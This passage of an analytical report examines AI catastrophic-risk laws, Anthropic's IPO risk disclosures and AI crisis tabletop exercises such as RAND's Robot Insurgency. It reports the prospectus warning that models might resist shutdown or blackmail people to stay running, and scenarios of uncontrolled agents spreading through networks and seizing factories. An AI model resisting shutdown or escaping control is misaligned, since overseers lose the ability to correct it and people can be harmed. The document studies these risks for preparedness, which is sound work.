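| Bostrom and Cirkovic's example of a global catastrophe | 10 million | $10 trillion |
| Anthropic, "catastrophic risk" | No number; includes existential threats | No number |

The low figure makes the law useful as an early warning, because a company must assess accidents much more likely than the end of civilisation. But a director can't assume that a report on "catastrophic risk" for California deals with the largest dangers. Anthropic handles the legal definition in separate documents. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) likewise published a governance framework for its legal duties alongside its own Preparedness Framework.

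New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments it closely resembles SB 53, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. (California shortens this to 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.)

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their most powerful models. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories must examine four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must define risk levels by a model's capabilities and may add probability estimates, which is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended. They must also assign responsibility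 for overseeing these risks, for example to a board committee.

The newest commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

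| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | First deadline on 31 December | None |

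The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A European fine of 3% of its revenue over the previous year would be about $1 billion. SB 53 may have more effect through directors' duty of oversight than through its fines, since a developer that ignores its own published framework now breaks Californian law, and directors can't knowingly allow that.

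None of these rules sets a maximum probability of disaster or bans models above a given capability threshold. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds, which gives companies a reason to promise less. The outside auditors could help if they examine whether the safeguards work, but if they check only that a company followed its own procedures, they could approve a weak framework. The nuclear industry's inspectors, by contrast, spent weeks at each plant and graded it against the others.

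### Anthropic warns its investors

American law requires companies to publish a prospectus listing their risks before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, has 335 pages, 93 of them on risk factors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares this with 38 of more than 250 pages in the prospectus of SpaceX, which also develops AI. Anthropic warns that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation.

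Some readers regard the risk disclosures in Anthropic's IPO filing as candid. David Hsu, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, said in CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic wanted investors to fund a race towards greater autonomy in AI, yet admitted that its models might advance faster than its ability to keep them safe. Few companies have told prospective shareholders that their industry's products might endanger humanity. Anthropic also warns that pursuing its public purpose may cost shareholders money.

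Mowshowitz argues on thezvi that Anthropic plays down the danger in the same document. He says the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats the difficulty of controlling AI mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and understates how much it would sacrifice for safety. He thinks Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

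The page count does not settle this, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits, and many of the 93 pages cover routine matters such as keeping staff and buying computing power. The wording gives Mowshowitz's view more support. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. The quoted warnings about existential risk include no such timeframe. But a prospectus is meant to describe threats to an investment, so it naturally focuses on what a disaster would do to Anthropic.

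The warning about insurance may be the most useful one for directors. Anthropic states that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, the victims would bear most of the loss.

Investors can't be relied on to push down an AI company's share price when its work risks human extinction. They can sell if they fear lawsuits or new regulations, but Mowshowitz points out that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. Nobody can profit from predicting human extinction, so even well-informed investors have little reason to factor it into the price.

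## AI crisis exercises and what they teach, 2018 to 2026

Safety frameworks list what executives should check before they release a model, but don't give them practice in deciding whether to release it. Tabletop exercises are meant to provide that practice. Participants take roles and respond to a simulated crisis as it unfolds, as diplomats did in RAND's games of the 1950s. Since 2018, several groups have written such exercises about advanced AI for officials, executives and AI researchers.

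### Inside Intelligence Rising

Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) conceived one of the best-known games, Intelligence Rising. CSER traces the idea to a three-person role-play about the future of AI that Avin joined in Oxford in 2017, which "did not end well". In the first version, players could attempt anything, and an expert facilitator decided what happened. The designers later fixed each team's powers and resources and the technologies it could develop. This made sessions more consistent and let people with less expertise run them.

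A session usually has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours. In the typical game described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), two teams play governments, such as China and the United States, and two play technology companies. Each turn covers two years, and a game often spans ten to fourteen years. Under the original rules, play normally continued until somebody developed "radically transformative" AI, which would change most of life in ways that nobody could practically reverse.

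In one online version, each team had a budget, AI researchers called "talent", and scores for military, diplomatic and cyber power. Each turn, teams assigned their talent to research and could take two other actions, openly or in secret. Finishing a research paper unlocked new products. The facilitator decided the results of actions, sometimes with dice, and added events such as elections.

In one game with those rules, the teams were the United States, China, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent. The American team wanted a treaty, and over six simulated years it persuaded the others to stop most research that would make AI more capable. The treaty had no arbiter and did not bind companies that nobody was playing, so those companies continued their research. Meanwhile, China's player, who had played before, secretly built up cyber power. When the treaty was hurriedly redrafted,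 this player left out a promise not to hack, and the Americans signed without noticing.

In the game, when the Americans saw that China was ahead, they agreed to ignore Alphabet's development of cyber weapons. Alphabet then openly tried to build human-level AI. The facilitator told China's player privately that other countries would condone a military response, and China attacked Alphabet's headquarters. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons but could not stop China. China spent years checking its own advanced AI, released it safely after a roll of a ten-sided die, and used it to rule the world.

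One American player was unnerved by how easily the team had given up on cooperation. The team had already used both its actions when Alphabet broke the treaty, and had about two minutes to think of something else. A lecture on arms races can't make a listener feel the temptation to abandon cooperation. But the rules contributed to that temptation, because either one team would win or everyone would lose.

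### What three facilitators concluded from 43 games

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) looked back on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024 and described twelve recurring patterns. The most prominent was a race between technology companies, which were "emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally" (quoted in Axios). Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. Teams often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity was a major factor, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. Misinformation and bias caused problems long before the most powerful systems arrived.

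These findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, as the paper acknowledges. People tend to remember a simulated nuclear war better than dull negotiations, and a word like "generally" could mean 25 of the 43 games or 42 of them. The designers had also built fast technical progress and a lead for companies into the game, so a race between companies is an unsurprising result. The patterns are more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for estimating how often it would.

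The format also limits who will play. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten the game and that "it just doesn't work", although there is an abbreviated version that takes about three hours. Online players tend to lose interest or answer their emails.

### RAND's two-hour format

RAND's "Day After" exercises take two hours and require no preparation, so they fit more easily into a senior official's diary. The format comes from a nuclear proliferation project that RAND carried out for the US Air Force after the Cold War. Teams received a scenario in which somebody had used nuclear weapons against the United States, an ally or another country, and had to work out a policy response (Millot, Molander and Wilson, *“The Day After...” Study*, 1993). The exercises started with the disaster to draw attention to the day before it, when leaders could still have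 prevented it or prepared. By repeating each game with many groups, RAND also learned which policies Washington would probably argue about in a real crisis.

RAND adapted the format for artificial general intelligence in 2025. Ten to sixteen players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis. An expert briefs them, a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and notetakers record the discussion. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present, so players can't assume somebody has already fixed today's weaknesses.

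*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four games that used a two-turn scenario called Robot Insurgency. The first was played in spring 2025.

In turn 1, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts much of the country, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to advise the president on how to respond and prevent another attack.

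In all four games, the players argued about who was responsible, because the best responses to each suspect were incompatible. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilise forces around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI agent had done it, they needed China's immediate help to lock down networks. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

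**Turn 2.** A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Players in every game now wanted to counterattack, proposing anything from cutting off one data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted a back channel to China, which they would have needed to set up beforehand. In one game, somebody pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone network, so the government would struggle to coordinate any plan. In groups that discussed the public's role, some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would smash equipment the country needed. At the end, the facilitator asked everyone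 to reconsider the advice they had given in turn 1.

The players have good reason to want to find the culprit, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that China attacked and a 40% chance that a rogue agent did. The table lists the total damage in billions of dollars.

| Response | China attacked | A rogue agent attacked | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
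| Confront China | 100 | 900 | 420 |
| Cooperate with China | 300 | 200 | 260 |
| Find out first, then choose | 100 | 200 | 140 |

Although China is the more likely attacker, cooperation is better than confrontation unless the players are more than about 78% sure that China is responsible. Knowing the culprit would save an expected $120 billion, provided the investigation finished before the damage grew.

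Of the 50 players in the four games, only 17 were current or former government officials, and seven of those had been senior principals. The other 33 were analysts, mostly from RAND. One game had a single official and eleven analysts, so its discussion is weak evidence of how a real cabinet would behave.

The later Hugging Face breach supports the concern about attribution, because the victim could not tell whose agent had attacked it. It is much weaker evidence about the second turn, since the attack did not spread worldwide.

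### What RAND's players asked for

RAND has used the same format with many other scenarios. Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 games with nine scenarios in about the first year, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total in the hundreds.

Several of RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports cover one scenario each. In the games described by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), China announced a $200 billion project to reach AGI within a year, while an American company claimed to have reached it already and asked for government support. In those described by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), players responded to the accidental release of a virus designed with AI, as several states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. In the report on "societal warfare", China exploited Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, then attacked AI infrastructure.

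| Scenario | Games and players | What players wanted most, or found hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 games | A credible way to check a company's technical claims |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 games, 50 players | Fast attribution, resilient infrastructure and a plan made in advance |
| Viral Uplift | 10 games, 119 players | Biological surveillance and early warning |
| Societal Warfare | 7 games | Telling protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart quickly enough to act |
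| Two economic and business scenarios | 26 games, usually 10–16 players each | Keeping up with job losses and the power of AI companies |
| Criminal misuse of a national AI model | 3 games, 15–20 players each | Agreed triggers for declaring a national crisis |

The economic games ran from April 2025 to May 2026, and the players included business leaders as well as former officials. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that players in nearly every game warned that AI could eliminate whole categories of jobs faster than retraining or unemployment benefits could respond. They noticed that American income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed help. They also feared that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to rival governments. The players found no good answer to competition with China, since adopting AI quickly could cause unrest at home and adopting it slowly could leave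 the United States behind. RAND recommended emergency spending that would start automatically once job losses passed a set level.

A separate RAND synthesis on loss of control covers 26 games that RAND ran between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios. The scenarios included a cyberattack, an energy crisis in Europe and another on the Korean peninsula. Players had to respond as society, the economy and technical control of AI all came under threat. The economic report also covers 26 games and includes one of the same scenarios, about business and civil society, so adding the two totals would count some games twice.

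The exercises with the most senior participants took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions that RAND Europe developed with the British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. Senior officials played cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' government had funded and promoted, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a rival developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

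The officials spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem. Acting against FlowGPT meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the danger. They concluded that practical advice for the organisations most at risk would help more than silence or a general warning. A board could learn from the same exercise, because directors also find it awkward to admit that a product they have promoted is dangerous.

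### Other games, and the companies' own rehearsals

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, runs a game in which one player acts as the AI systems. This player talks to the others, who can't check the AIs' goals, whereas the agents in Robot Insurgency never speak. The group drew on about 25 such exercises for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In one of the scenario's two endings, the United States and China keep racing and AI exterminates humanity, and in the other, the leading American company slows down in time. A game that starts from this scenario and ends the same way would not independently confirm it.

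In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately rehearsing for the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophe. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026) reprints the report. The executives thought the most likely disaster was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. They considered both a swarm of agents escaping from a test and a criminal misusing a model already on sale. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months.

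OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios but said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Companies in other industries also rehearse emergencies, as Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* points out. Some security specialists doubt the more extreme predictions. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes Greg Notch, technology chief of the security company Expel, who called a takeover of the internet by AI agents "far-fetched".

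The planning that Axios described focuses mainly on educating members of Congress and shaping the laws they might pass after a disaster. This has some public benefit, because frightened legislators who don't understand the technology could easily pass a bad law. But a company that has rehearsed its testimony to Congress still needs to practise stopping a runaway agent and warning the hospitals it might affect. OpenAI's statement is too general to show whether it practises both.

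### Which lessons come from the designers

Players can only react to the scenario the designer wrote, so some findings partly reflect the designer's assumptions. The table lists recurring lessons and the scenario features that might have produced them.

| Lesson | Where it appears | What the designers had built in |
|---|---|---|
| Competition pushes safety aside | Intelligence Rising, and in part RAND's economic games | Rapid progress and strong rivals |
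| Governments know too little about AI models | Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, the European exercises | No trustworthy independent tests of FlowGPT |
| Leaders must identify the attacker quickly | Robot Insurgency, Societal Warfare | A hidden or disguised attacker |
| Countries can't arrange cooperation in the middle of a crisis | Robot Insurgency, the European exercises | A threat that crosses borders within days |
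| Officials disagree about when a problem becomes a crisis | The European exercises | An ambiguous threat, but no instruction to argue about it |

The last lesson probably depends least on the script, because the players could have agreed on an answer and moved on. The demand for a back channel to China is also informative, because the players in all four Robot Insurgency games could have chosen to act alone. By contrast, the conclusion that a downloadable model is hard to control mostly repeats a premise of FlowGPT's second turn.

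Agreement between games would be more convincing if their designers had started with different beliefs. CSER, the AI Futures Project and RAND's AGI centre all take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. RAND's centre receives gifts from donors who support AI safety work, such as Jaan Tallinn and Longview, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. Someone who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did might write a game in which companies have years to fix each flaw, and its players would probably reach calmer conclusions.

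War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that war games also give players a strong bias towards action. Somebody who has set aside an afternoon to manage a crisis will rarely recommend waiting for more information, even when waiting is the best choice.

Designers can test for these effects by changing one assumption at a time. Smith and colleagues suggest future runs of Robot Insurgency in which players can identify the attacker quickly, or in which the government has already invested in protecting infrastructure. If players handle the crisis much better with one of these changes, the case for funding it is stronger. If they still disagree and delay when they can identify the attacker quickly, slow attribution was not their main problem.

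### What players take away

A game can produce useful ideas for policy without making its players better at handling a crisis. Researchers have studied the effect on players mostly in health care. Hsu and colleagues (2004) reviewed how hospitals train staff for mass-casualty incidents and found only 21 suitable studies, most with serious weaknesses. Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed exercises for health emergencies more broadly. The studies in such reviews measured participants' confidence and familiarity with emergency plans far more often than their later performance.

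Familiarity with a plan is useful because a hospital manager who has practised it knows whom to telephone, and might save an hour in an emergency. Confidence is a more doubtful benefit, because someone can become surer of a bad decision. Hospital exercises also have an advantage over AI exercises because doctors largely agree on how to treat bombing victims, while nobody has an established procedure for a rogue AI agent. Even correct lessons have no effect if nobody acts on them, as happened with most of the lessons from Britain's 2016 pandemic exercise.

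There is even less evidence on AI games. CSER surveys players of Intelligence Rising before and after each game, but does not appear to have published the results. One of the game's stated purposes is to make transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible" to policy teams and students, so a survey that found players more worried afterwards would show that the game had achieved this purpose, not that players had become better at judging the danger.

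### An hour at Harvard

The most detailed before-and-after figures come from a March 2026 lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote on the danger of superhuman AI. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then put counterarguments to Soares for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

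*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

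The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. The median makes the change look larger because people chose from seven ranges, and it moved from the middle of one (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%).

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
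| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers changed their minds most, and their confidence rose most. They may have had the most to learn, or they may have known too few counterarguments to resist a skilled speaker. Only two experts changed their minds, which is far too few to show which explanation is right.

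Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience had chosen to attend a talk with a provocative title, and that people may have felt pressure to report more concern afterwards. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, which had no comparison group. To find out how much of the change came from rhetoric, an organiser could randomly assign half of an audience to hear an equally skilled sceptic instead. If that half became less worried by the same amount, the experiment would show mainly that people tend to believe whoever they have just heard.

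### Why a changed belief is not a better one

The event raised the Harvard audience's average from 50.5% to 56.9%. Treated as a single forecast, the average became more accurate if the right probability is above the midpoint, 53.7%, and less accurate if it is below. The size of the change doesn't show which is true. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question that left out the assumption about unimpeded companies.

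After the event, 28% of the audience called themselves very or completely confident, up from 17%, but that increase can't settle the question either. The hour of discussion produced no new empirical evidence, although it may have introduced people to arguments they had not considered. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, by contrast, superforecasters and specialists disagreed about as much after four months of argument as they had before.

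A belief can also change without affecting any decision. A director whose estimate of the probability of a catastrophe rises from 50% to 70% should already have been taking the danger extremely seriously. A rise from 0.1% to 2% is smaller in percentage points, but it multiplies the expected harm by twenty and may lead a director to approve a safeguard that previously looked too expensive.

### A trial that would measure decisions

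A better test would compare what trained and untrained leaders do. There is a precedent for running crisis games as a proper experiment. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a think tank in Washington held a series of simulations in early 2023 as a randomised controlled trial, with players who had at least ten years of experience in national security. It varied what they knew about a rival power's use of AI and studied how they handled the crisis. A trial of training could borrow the method and vary the preparation instead:

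1. Recruit existing leadership teams of about five people from companies and government departments, and assign them at random to two groups.
2. Give one group an AI crisis game. Give the other a briefing of the same length with the same facts, to separate the effect of playing from the effect of being informed.
3. Six months later, put every team through a new crisis written by people who had no part in the training. If the game was about a cyberattack, the new crisis could involve a contaminated vaccine.
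4. Include false alarms, so that a team can't do well simply by shutting everything down.
5. Have judges who don't know which team had which training score the decisions by rules fixed in advance.
6. After a year, check what the teams have done at work. An unannounced drill could time how long a company takes to disconnect an AI agent at two in the morning.

Teams in the briefing group could play the game once the trial was over, so nobody would have to miss it.

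The false alarms matter because training could make leaders too quick to shut systems down. In an invented example, untrained teams shut down their systems in 50% of real emergencies and 10% of false alarms, and trained teams do so in 90% and 60%. If the trial tested only real emergencies, the training would look excellent. But suppose only five alarms in every 100 are real, and each needless shutdown costs $10 million. For every 100 alarms, training would then lead to shutdowns in two more real emergencies on average, but also to 47.5 more needless shutdowns, costing $475 million.

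| Result per 100 alarms | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Real emergencies missed | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Needless shutdowns | 9.5 | 57 |
| Total cost if a missed emergency costs $100 million | $345 million | $620 million |
| Total cost if a missed emergency costs $1 billion | $2.6 billion | $1.1 billion |

The training leads to worse results in ordinary emergencies and better results in very large ones, and it breaks even when a missed emergency costs about $240 million. Organisers therefore have to decide which disasters the training is for before they can say whether it works. They should also count losses to people outside the company.

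Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 40% of untrained teams make the right decision and training raises this to 60%. The organisers would need about 95 teams in each group, or roughly 950 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance. That is expensive, but RAND has already run hundreds of games. A trial with 13 teams in each group would use as many sessions as RAND's economic report covers, but it could reliably detect only a very large improvement, such as a rise from 25% to 75%.
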